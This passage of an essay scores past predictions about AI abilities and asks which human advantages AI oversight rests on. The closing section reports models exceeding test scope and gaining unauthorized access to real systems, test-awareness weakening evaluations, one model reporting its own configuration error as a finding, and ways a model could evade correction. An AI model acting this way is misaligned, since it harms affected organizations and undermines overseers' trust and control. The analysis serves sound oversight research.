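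Medical researchers have this problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. The usual solution is a method that the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. Applied to claims, it estimates *S*(*t*), the chance that a claim lasts longer than *t* years:

*S*(*t*) = the product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over every age, up to *t*, at which a claim fell

Here *d* is the number of claims that fell at that age, and *n* is the number that had reached that age without falling and were still under observation. A claim that still stands counts in *n* only up to its present age.

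Of five claims from the table, Elson's was proved wrong after one year, Levesque's after eight and Karpathy's after ten. Brooks's claim about door-to-door taxis has held for nine years and Wozniak's for 19.

1. At one year, one of the five falls. *S* = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.
2. At eight years, one of the remaining four falls. *S* = 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6.
3. At nine years, Brooks's claim drops out without falling. *S* stays at 0.6, but only two claims are left.
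4. At ten years, one of those two falls. *S* = 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3.

Two of the five claims still stand, but Brooks's is less than ten years old and might not last that long. The estimated chance of a claim lasting more than ten years is therefore 30% rather than 40%.

The same steps for all twenty claims give these results:

| Age in years | Claims under observation | Claims that fell | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
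| 0 | 20 | 2 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 18 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 15 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 14 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 7 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 3 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On this estimate, it takes 50 years for half of all claims to fall, compared with eight for the fallen claims alone. The 50-year figure depends heavily on Brooks's claims, which are six of the twenty. Without them, it drops to 16 years. The last row is zero only because the oldest claim in the table has fallen. If some system had understood the pen sentence in 2020, four years before Farrell reported it, the last value would be 0.18.

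A deeper problem is that the method relies on a claim's age, while the calendar year seems to matter much more. Bar-Hillel's claim about the pen lasted 64 years and LeCun's about the table lasted three, yet both fell in 2024. By the end of 2013, the claims listed in the table had stood for a combined total of about 220 years, and only one had fallen. Since then they have stood for about 120 more, and eight have fallen. Choosing 2014 as the dividing line after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast, but any year near it would also show a large one. Machines that learn from huge amounts of data arrived in those years and overturned both old and new claims. So the 50-year figure is no guide to how long a claim made today will last.

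### Which claims fell?

| | Claims | Fell | Stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By kind** | | | |
| Permanent | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Method | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Timing | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| **By ability** | | | |
| Seeing | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Language and common sense | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Moving, handling and driving | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Learning from little | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Timing claims look the safest, but six of the seven that stand are Brooks's, and he deliberately gave all of his "not before" dates far in the future. Two permanent claims are too few to support a conclusion about that kind.

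The claims about methods divide more clearly, by whether the method uses hand-written rules or learns from data. Both claims that hand-written rules would fail still stand. Of the six claims that a system that learns from data would fail, five have proved wrong, and the sixth, Chollet's, is only two years old.

The largest difference is between claims about physical abilities, where one of nine has fallen, and all other claims, where eight of eleven have. If claims in both groups were equally likely to fall, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. That calculation treats the claims as independent, but Brooks's six predictions all reflect one person's view of robotics. Counting them as a single claim raises the figure to 14%, which is weak evidence of a difference. Most of the physical claims are also recent. The difference may well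 be real, but twenty claims are too few to establish it, so the case for it has to rest on evidence of what robots can and cannot do.

### Which claims get remembered?

These twenty claims are not a random sample of what people have said about machines. Some are famous because they failed, such as Munroe's comic, which became a joke about how fast the problem was solved. Others are famous because they held, and Dreyfus would have far fewer readers today if rule-based programs had acquired common sense in the 1970s. Brooks's predictions are easy to find because he scores them every January. The famous failures make sceptics look worse than they were, while the famous claims that held and Brooks's predictions make them look better, and there is no way to tell which effect is larger.

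The table omits vague claims because nobody can say exactly what would refute them. These include Karpathy's "really, really far away", Bender and Koller's general claim about meaning, LeCun's claim that text alone will never produce human-level AI, and Brooks's predictions about a robot dog and a six-year-old's understanding. A claim that names no test cannot be counted as wrong, so the table puts the people who took the most care to be clear at a disadvantage.

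The choice of test also changes the results. Dreyfus's claim about digital computers lasts 50 years if the test is naming objects in photographs, but 32 years if it is chess, where he expected computers to achieve only a little more. A scorer who considered only whether the driver's seat was empty would count Brooks's prediction about door-to-door taxis as wrong.

### Expecting too much too soon

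A table of sceptical claims also leaves out everyone who made the opposite mistake of overestimating machines. The best-known example is the project referred to in the hidden caption of Munroe's comic. In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) asked a group of summer workers at MIT to build "a significant part of a visual system". In July their programs were to separate likely objects from the background in camera pictures of balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, set against a plain background. In August they would move on to objects like a cigarette packet with writing on it, then to tools and cups. The final goal was to name the objects by matching them with a list of known ones.

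Papert's plan was more modest than solving vision in one summer, as people often retell it. He chose the task partly because students could work on its pieces separately. He was still far too hopeful about the last step, since programs that could reliably name everyday objects in ordinary photographs arrived about 46 years later.

Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the sentence to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. On either date, he was wrong by decades. In a less well-known part of the passage, Simon expected people to keep their greatest economic advantage in jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings, and in services where people deal with each other face to face. He picked out the same physical skills that have held up best in the table.

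In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with a baby's latent intelligence would follow at many times the cost, and "the baby Newton" for a little more money. From there, machines would design better machines. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

Such quotations give an exaggerated picture of what researchers believed. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, as promising a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser also reports a 1972 survey in which 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years and were wrong. Hardly anyone quotes the 42% who said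 it would take more than 50 years.

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions going back to the 1950s, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The experts contradicted each other, often by fifty years or more. Of their 62 predictions, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, a similar share to the non-experts' 13 of 33. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

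They conclude that expertise does not improve predictions of dates, and suggest that this is because experts almost never find out whether they were right. The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks, because it shows only that people have always tended to look about twenty years ahead, not that the latest predictions are wrong. Someone who said "16 to 25 years" in 2012 meant 2028 to 2037.

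The collection has its own bias. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts by individuals in a later version and found that 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists who knew each other in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The organisation that gathered the forecasts had close ties to the futurists. A search of the machine-learning community might have found quite different dates.

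It would also have been hard to know at the time whom to believe. The plan for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which launched AI as a field, was wildly optimistic. But Dreyfus was an outsider with a background in philosophy, and Armstrong and colleagues judge that the Dartmouth forecast should have been more reliable than his by every reasonable standard.

### The 2016 survey

A fairer test sets the questions before anyone knows the answers. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied to the survey in May and June 2016. For each of 32 tasks, at least 24 people estimated when it would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could manage it within a year if it chose to.

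Levermore (2023) scored the answers in February 2023. By his reading, the researchers had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be done by then, and ten were. He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Perfect forecasts score 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.27 if all their dates had been one and a half times as far away, and 0.29 if all had been nearer by the same factor. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score rose to 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first.

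The total came out right partly because errors cancelled. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than forecast at writing text and code, and slower at games and robotics. The gap between these two groups has since grown much wider.

| Task | Middle forecast in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | Start of 2022 | Still open in December 2026 |
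| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | Late 2024 | Still open in December 2026 |
| Write simple, readable Python code | Mid-2024 | Done by February 2023 |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks at school | Start of 2026 | 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | Around 2060 | Partly done in 2026 |

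The date for the essay task is based on GPT-4, which in March 2023 got the top grade on an American history exam for advanced high-school students that includes essays. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam contest, in which the best student scored 90. The last task is only partly done because it also requires machines to choose which theorems to prove.

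The claim about laundry is the hardest to judge. Robots now fold unfamiliar clothes for hours, but no company seems to have shown one that keeps up with a shop employee. A laboratory could have such a robot without having shown it, but that seems unlikely because so many companies are competing to sell laundry robots.

In 2016, researchers expected robots to fold laundry 28 years before machines could match the best mathematics students. Machines caught up with the students 24 years earlier than forecast, but the date forecast for laundry passed nearly five years ago and robots have still not met the forecast. The sample is also imperfect, since Grace and colleagues chose the tasks after interviewing machine-learning researchers, and only a few of the 32 involve a robot.

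The wording of a question also affected the dates. When asked when AI would have an even chance of composing a top-forty song, the researchers typically said in ten years, but when asked for the chance that it would happen within ten years, they typically said 27.5%. Grace and colleagues averaged the two versions, while Levermore used only the first and so worked from slightly different dates.

On the most general question, when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents in 2016 gave an even chance of this happening within 45 years, or by about 2061. The estimate hardly changed in later rounds of the survey until October 2023, when Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers. These researchers gave an even chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

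### Forecasts since 2024

Even that shift was too small for some subjects. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the question closest to pure mathematics was when AI would solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow.

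Todd (2026) cites that forecast in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, a review of 18 months of predictions. He finds that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI researchers did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

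He includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasters expected. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027. One reason he gives is that he expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala made a related point in 2012, that people can estimate how long hard work will take but not when an insight will come. Their example was a famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

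Some forecasts did overestimate progress. Todd himself expected the leading AI companies to be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, which now looks too high. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI overtakes people within a few years. They found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they described, and in July 2026 they raised this estimate to about 75%. Their forecast was still much closer than those that were decades too slow.

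Todd was evaluating forecasts from his own side of the debate, over a short period in which progress happened to speed up. The forecasts he checked were about mathematics, programming, office work and company revenue, and none were about robots. Optimists did much worse with forecasts about vehicles, such as the driverless-car promises on Brooks's chart.

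## Does any rule tell which human abilities machines will match last?

Surveys and individual forecasters have been wrong by decades, in both directions, about when machines would match human abilities. A rule that gave the correct order would be useful even without dates, and researchers have proposed several.

### Old skills and new ones

Moravec's own rule ranks skills by how long ago they evolved. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his explanation that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold "a billion years of experience", while reasoning is "the thinnest veneer of human thought". Natural selection has refined seeing and moving for so long that people do them extremely well, so engineers have a lot to copy. Moravec thought abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and that it feels difficult because people are still bad at it, so a machine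 does not have to be very good at it to match them.

Taken literally, this means machines should match the newest skills first. Chess is about 1,500 years old and formal proof about 2,500. Speech is much older. Grasping hands go back more than 50 million years, to early primates, and walking on four legs more than 350 million. Eyes are roughly 500 million years old, so machines should match seeing last.

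Machines mastered chess early and have been slow to master the use of hands, as Moravec would expect, but sight doesn't fit his pattern. Networks could name objects in photographs about as well as people by 2015, four years before machines passed the Winograd test and eleven years before they proved major theorems. Using hands is a much younger skill than sight, yet robots still lag behind people at it. Moravec's defenders can answer that naming objects is a small part of seeing, and that models still misjudge depth and distance. If so, "seeing" covers several skills that machines acquire years apart, and evolutionary age doesn't tell us which of them comes first.

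Moravec also tied his argument to computing power, which makes it easier to test. In *The Universal Robot*, a paper from the early 1990s, he expected a thousandfold increase over the next decade to make possible robots with "reptile-like sensory and motor competence". According to his later essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, the computing power available at a given price roughly doubled each year in the 1990s, which amounts to about a thousandfold increase over the decade. Computing power therefore grew about as much as he expected, but robots still lacked a reptile's competence. In 2004 none of the vehicles in DARPA's race got far across a desert where lizards run and catch insects, so robots evidently lacked something besides computing power.

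Moravec was also more careful in what he said about reasoning than people who repeat his paradox. In *Ripples and Puddles*, an essay for Edge, he wrote that a program found proofs about as well as a novice logician in 1956, but that computers remained "shallow bowls" outside such narrow fields. Machines took another 70 years to prove theorems that had defeated the best mathematicians. Narayanan's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* suggests an explanation. Reasoning may depend on everything animal brains learned earlier, so a machine may not be able to acquire it as a separate skill. The history fits this quite well, since programs that only manipulated symbols stalled, and the systems that proved the famous theorems had first learned from an enormous range of human writing.

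### Which tasks get noticed?

Narayanan's main objection, from January 2026, is that the paradox reflects what AI researchers find interesting. They ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines and mostly avoid tasks that look hopeless, which leaves the tasks on which the two differ. The table uses his examples with invented numbers, assuming 100 tasks, 25 of each kind.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
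|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Tic-tac-toe, measuring an image's brightness: 25 tasks, researchers notice 5 | Playing soccer: 25 tasks, researchers notice all |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web: 25 tasks, researchers notice all | Predicting stock prices, spotting hit songs: 25 tasks, researchers notice 5 |

Of the 100 tasks, half of those that are easy for people are easy for machines, and so are half of those that are hard for people. The correlation between human and machine difficulty is therefore zero. Among the 60 tasks that researchers notice, only 5 of the 30 that are easy for people are easy for machines (17%), compared with 25 of the 30 that are hard for people (83%). The correlation is now (5 × 5 − 25 × 25) / (30 × 30), or about −0.67. If researchers ignored every task that is easy for both or hard for both, the correlation would be −1, entirely because of which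 tasks they chose.

This shows only that the pattern could be an illusion. Nobody can fill in the real numbers, because nobody has a list of all possible tasks. The objection also applies only to comparisons between the two rows. Nearly all the recorded claims about infants' abilities belong in the top row, and within that row, claims about physical skills have held up better than the rest. Choosing only tasks that people find easy cannot explain that difference.

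Tasks can also move between cells. In January 2026, most people would have put the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, in the bottom right cell with the stock prices, but it moved to another cell before the end of the year.

### The proofs of 2026

Narayanan wrote in his essay that AI reasoning good enough to replace experts in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved", and that much of his work is based on the idea that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth. The mathematician Daniel Litt, who follows AI closely, was similarly cautious that month. He put the models at "about the level of a contest problem", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*.

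On May 20, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among a given number of points on a plane. Quanta Magazine called it the first historically significant proof by an AI model. By August, OpenAI's Astra had solved ten more open problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems without success, and that AI had not yet solved any of the Millennium Prize problems. The Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow was solved in September.

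On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results at once. One was a way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers in about *n*^2.25 steps. Decades of earlier work had lowered the exponent only to about 2.37. Another was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a fast program can approximate the best answer to many practical problems. Three computer scientists who had heard rumours of the proof hurried to publish their own milestone first, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, found the paper horribly written and its central construction "alien craziness", unlike the ones she knew. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reported her reaction in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). A further result answered a question that Aaronson and a colleague had posed in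 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can differ from a simple estimate. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls a dinner on November 19 at which someone asked whether an AI proof was still several years away. He woke up to the news that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided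 the search and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a conjecture from the late 1970s that researchers had treated as a warm-up for P versus NP, the central problem of computer science (Aaronson, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026).

Superhuman reasoning is therefore no myth in mathematics, but Narayanan's narrower judgement has done better. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six leading models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees. Narayanan had contrasted closed fields such as chess with open ones, and ordinary research is still open-ended, unlike proving a stated theorem. Mathematics does not fit neatly into either group, because the rules for checking a proof are as strict as those of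 chess, but finding one may require new ideas. If every field is reclassified as closed once machines master it, the distinction can never be proved wrong. Narayanan allowed that he might be wrong about reasoning and that a breakthrough could come the next day. He gave no dates for hit songs or undeciphered scripts, so those examples cannot be scored.

### One second of thought

Andrew Ng, who had led AI teams at Google and Baidu, gave executives a rule that is almost the opposite of Moravec's. Ng (2016) wrote in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now* that if a mental task takes most people less than a second, "we can probably automate it" either now or soon. His examples were spotting suspicious behaviour on security video, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts. In a talk the next year, transcribed in *AI is the new electricity*,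 he called the rule "highly imperfect" and added that some longer jobs, such as a security guard's, are sequences of one-second judgements.

Ng's one-second rule worked well for naming objects and for spotting pedestrians, which driverless taxis now do all day. It did badly on other things people see at a glance. Ten years later, the best models still often misjudge whether a car would fit into a gap. The rule doesn't help with slower tasks either. Ng never said machines would find those hard, but a reader who took one second as the boundary would have expected proving theorems to be among the last abilities machines would match.

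Mitchell accuses Ng of repeating an old mistake of Herbert Simon's. Simon said that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than 100 milliseconds, "the time it takes you to recognize your mother", which overlooks how much unconscious work a fast judgement can require. She is right that speed does not make a task simple, but networks can learn tasks that are not simple. They need examples to do so, and Ng's point about this, made a few lines before his rule, has held up better than the rule. He calls the need for data the technology's "Achilles' heel", because a photo tagger might need hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures and a speech recogniser tens of thousands of hours of audio.

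### What people cannot explain or imagine

A 2014 paper by the economist David Autor, *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, gives a different reason why some jobs are hard to computerise. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. Someone who recognises a chair instantly may be unable to explain how, and so unable to write a program that does it. Computers should therefore do well at bookkeeping and badly at tasks that rely on judgement, flexibility and common sense.

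For hand-written rules, this is the best explanation available, and it shows why the claims that Dreyfus and Levy and Murnane made about that method have held up. Autor knew that machine learning might get around the problem, but he found its results uneven. Machine learning has since removed most of the obstacle, because a network can learn from labelled photographs of chairs without anyone having to explain what a chair is.

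Machines can now find mathematical proofs, although no mathematician can fully explain how to find one. A developer needs some way to recognise success, and logicians wrote down the rules for checking proofs long ago. People can also recognise success at many other tasks that they can't explain how to do.

The same confusion lies behind the common inference that if no one can imagine a program that does something, no machine will do it. Bar-Hillel reasoned this way about the pen sentence, and Levy and Murnane about left turns. The argument works only if someone has to imagine a program before it can exist. The developers of a translation network only had to imagine a way to train it, and nobody imagined its individual settings. Nobody had foreseen the construction in the Unique Games proof either.

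A more careful sceptic might therefore say that no one can imagine how to train such a machine. This is a better argument, but Bar-Hillel's case shows how it can fail. He could not imagine anyone supplying a machine with a universal encyclopedia, and fifty years later the web contained something close to one. Such advances look obvious afterwards. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people say that of course AI can solve Millennium Prize problems, and then name the next thing it can't do.

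Mitchell blames experts' misjudgements on four assumptions: that progress on a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence, that tasks easy for people are easy for machines, that a program or test involves the ability it is named after, and that intelligence needs no body. The second assumption matters most here. People are "largely unconscious of the complexity" of their own thinking, so they underestimate the difficulty of whatever they do without effort. This explains Papert's summer project and the promises of driverless cars by 2020 well.

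People also notice their effort when they do mathematics, which may lead them to overestimate how hard it is for a machine. Mitchell mentions that mathematics, go and translation had turned out to be relatively easy, but her paper as a whole warns against optimism, and the bigger mistakes about language and mathematics since 2021 have been pessimistic. She thought that common sense would require giving machines the core knowledge that infants have about objects and people. Language models acquired a good deal of it without anyone building it in. She also repeats Stuart Dreyfus's joke that such progress is like a monkey climbing a tree and claiming to be on the way to the moon. But the models that proved the theorems of 2026 descend directly from systems that predicted the next word, so that approach has gone surprisingly far. Her warnings about household robots still look sound.

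### Data and feedback

The remaining explanation is that machines learn fastest where they have many examples to copy, or can try things and find out at once whether they worked. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives the clearest version of the second half. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He lists five conditions:

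1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. The check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. Solutions can be ranked, so that a slightly better attempt earns a slightly better score.

Wei says digital progress has outrun physical progress because digital attempts are faster. A network improves by making attempts and adjusting itself after each score. If a program checks a solution in one second, a thousand computers running it can score 86.4 million attempts a day. A thousand robots that each take two minutes to fold a shirt can make only 720,000, and someone has to crumple the shirts again between attempts.

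The table below shows whether each rule implies that machines will match people early or late on each of eight abilities. It treats one second as a firm boundary, which is stricter than Ng intended, and applies Autor's argument without the exception for machine learning.

| Ability | Young skills first | One-second tasks first | Explainable tasks first | Data and feedback | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
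| Playing chess | Sooner | Later | Sooner | Sooner | Matched, 1997 |
| Naming objects in photographs | Later | Sooner | Later | Sooner | Matched, 2015 |
| Driving in mapped cities | Later | Sooner | Later | Sooner | Matched in some cities, from 2020 |
| Writing a school history essay | Sooner | Later | Later | Sooner | Matched, 2023 |
| Proving research theorems | Sooner | Later | Later | Sooner | Largely matched, 2026 |
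| Judging gaps and distances in pictures | Later | Sooner | Later | Unclear | Not matched |
| Noticing impossible events in videos | Later | Sooner | Later | Sooner | Not shown |
| Folding laundry as fast as a shop employee | Later | No prediction | Later | Later | Not shown |
| **Right / wrong** | 6 / 2 | 2 / 5 | 4 / 4 | 6 / 1 | |

The data and feedback rule fits best, but Moravec's rule is close behind, and eight hand-picked abilities aren't enough to show which is better. A stronger reason to favor data and feedback is that it also explains when machines improved. Object recognition improved suddenly three years after ImageNet supplied the labelled pictures. Moravec's rule doesn't explain that timing, because it depends on how long ago an ability evolved.

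The rule fails most clearly on video. Recordings are plentiful, and the next frame provides an automatic, immediate check on every prediction, yet the networks tested on *IntPhys 2* scored close to chance. Wei's fourth condition may explain why. Most of the error in predicting a frame comes from things like leaves and shadows, so a model can greatly improve its score without learning that hidden objects continue to exist. But it is easy to find such an explanation once the result is known. In 2012, Levesque and colleagues knew how much text there was but thought it would not help much with common sense.

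Narayanan's objection about which tasks people notice also applies to Wei's evidence. Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that machines have solved most of them. But researchers rarely build a benchmark around something they can't grade, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) acknowledge in *We tried to automate Epoch*. If machines had become good at giving advice that can only be judged after ten years, no benchmark score would show it.

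The rule also doesn't give dates. Programs that check proofs have existed since the late 1960s, more than half a century before machines could use them to settle famous conjectures. Companies' priorities also matter. Computers can check both mathematics and code, but Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record in math and trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in coding.

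On this view, machines should be slowest to match people at tasks where nobody has recorded how people do them, success takes years to show, and experts disagree about what success is. Choosing a research question is one example. Wei's example is nutrition, where anyone can quickly propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but testing it takes years. Machines should learn to fasten buttons much earlier, because anyone can see whether a button is done up, and the main thing missing is recordings of touch. If companies collect those recordings for years and robots still can't button a shirt, Moravec's explanation will seem more plausible than it does now.

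## Which human advantages does oversight of AI rest on, and how long might they last?

Some people treat AI's limitations as a reason not to worry about it. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling AI smarter than people, resigned and warned that the problem was urgent. LeCun replied that the field first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for a system smarter than a house cat. He compared Leike to someone in 1925 demanding urgent work on the safety of jets that would carry hundreds of people across oceans. That October he told *The Wall Street Journal* that fears of AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S."

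### The reassuring argument

Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. AI lacks abilities that a cat or a toddler has, such as understanding how objects behave.
2. A system without those abilities cannot do serious harm or resist correction.
3. The abilities will arrive slowly enough for people to see them coming.

LeCun's comparison with jets is a reasonable point about engineering, since a machine is hard to make safe before anyone knows how it will work. He still holds the first premise. At a conference in July 2026, as Dina reported, he called language models useful but said they would not lead to real intelligence. The conclusion also depends on the second premise, which usually goes unstated.

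Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' computer systems during security tests. One case, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That same month, the model's immediate predecessor scored 14.2% on BabyVision's picture puzzles, 80 points below adults.

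The models may not have meant any harm, since their instructions described a simulation with no internet access and a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. A later case is harder to excuse this way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. In all these tests, the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models.

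A model can do harm without a toddler's abilities. Breaking into a computer requires reading and writing code, which a model can do even if it can't count half-hidden blocks.

The incidents are weaker evidence about whether a model could resist correction. To avoid correction, a model would have to recognise when people were testing it, behave well until they stopped, and perhaps copy itself somewhere else. None of that requires hands or a good sense of distance. In March, METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, warned that Anthropic's alignment tests might be less informative because models notice they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the same possibility among its limitations.

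People's advantage in physical work does limit some of the most extreme dangers. An AI system that tried to do without people would still need power lines repaired and failed chips replaced, and robots can't do that yet. But software can pay people to do physical work, much as Waymo already pays gig workers to close its cars' doors.

### Spotting nonsense and judging work

Oversight means people checking, correcting or stopping what an AI system does. It relies on several human advantages, some more secure than others.

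One human advantage is noticing when a result makes no sense. Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra set too low a limit on how much text those models could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An experienced supervisor would probably have asked why so many answers were blank.

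As with SimpleBench's frying-pan question, the model probably had the knowledge it needed and failed to use it.

Judging the quality of open-ended work is a related advantage. Epoch AI tested six models on five categories of work that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded them by the standards it applies to people. In October, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if a person had submitted it. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart was hard to read, even though the model had many good examples to copy.

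The group had also removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Removing such tasks makes sense for a test of what models still do poorly, but it keeps the average score down.

In November, Hong reported results for newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on an index that combines many benchmarks. No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data center. Most important for oversight, models preferred their own output to better work by people. A model that grades its own work, or a closely related model's, may therefore approve the mistakes a supervisor most needs to find.

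AI systems are improving quickly at such work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators compare the results with a paid professional's. When the test came out in late 2025, the best system matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Part of the gain comes from better software around the model, and the system still falls short of the professional on about five projects in six.

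Both tests mostly measure the ability to do the work, but oversight depends on the ability to judge it. These abilities can differ, because people often recognise good work that they could not have produced.

### Eyes, hands and new situations

People can still walk into a laboratory, look at what is on the bench, and unplug a machine. Robots can't reliably do these things, and AI models still misjudge distances in pictures, so this advantage looks large.

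*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* calls it "false comfort" to assume that robotics will stay hard. Narayanan's example is computer vision, which people cited as the typical hard problem until the 2012 breakthrough. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind it in the 1980s, before Moravec published his book, but were not yet using the graphics chips that made them practical. The science needed for skilled robot hands may also exist already. Brooks would disagree, given his prediction about robot hands.

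Narayanan is right that nobody can rule out a breakthrough, but one in robotics would take longer to matter than one in software, because companies can copy a new model onto thousands of computers in a day, while somebody has to build each robot. That makes physical skill the most durable advantage on this list, though it helps little when software harms other software.

Coping with new situations looked like a strong human advantage until recently. Then the best models' scores on the games of ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months. Success in small games does not automatically carry over to streets, where Waymo's cars drove into a construction closure in November. But forecasters can no longer assume that a machine will fail at a task just because the task is new.

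### Persuasion

People who oversee AI also have to resist being talked out of a correct decision, and there is little sign that humans have an advantage at this. Hackenburg and colleagues, from AISI and the University of Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

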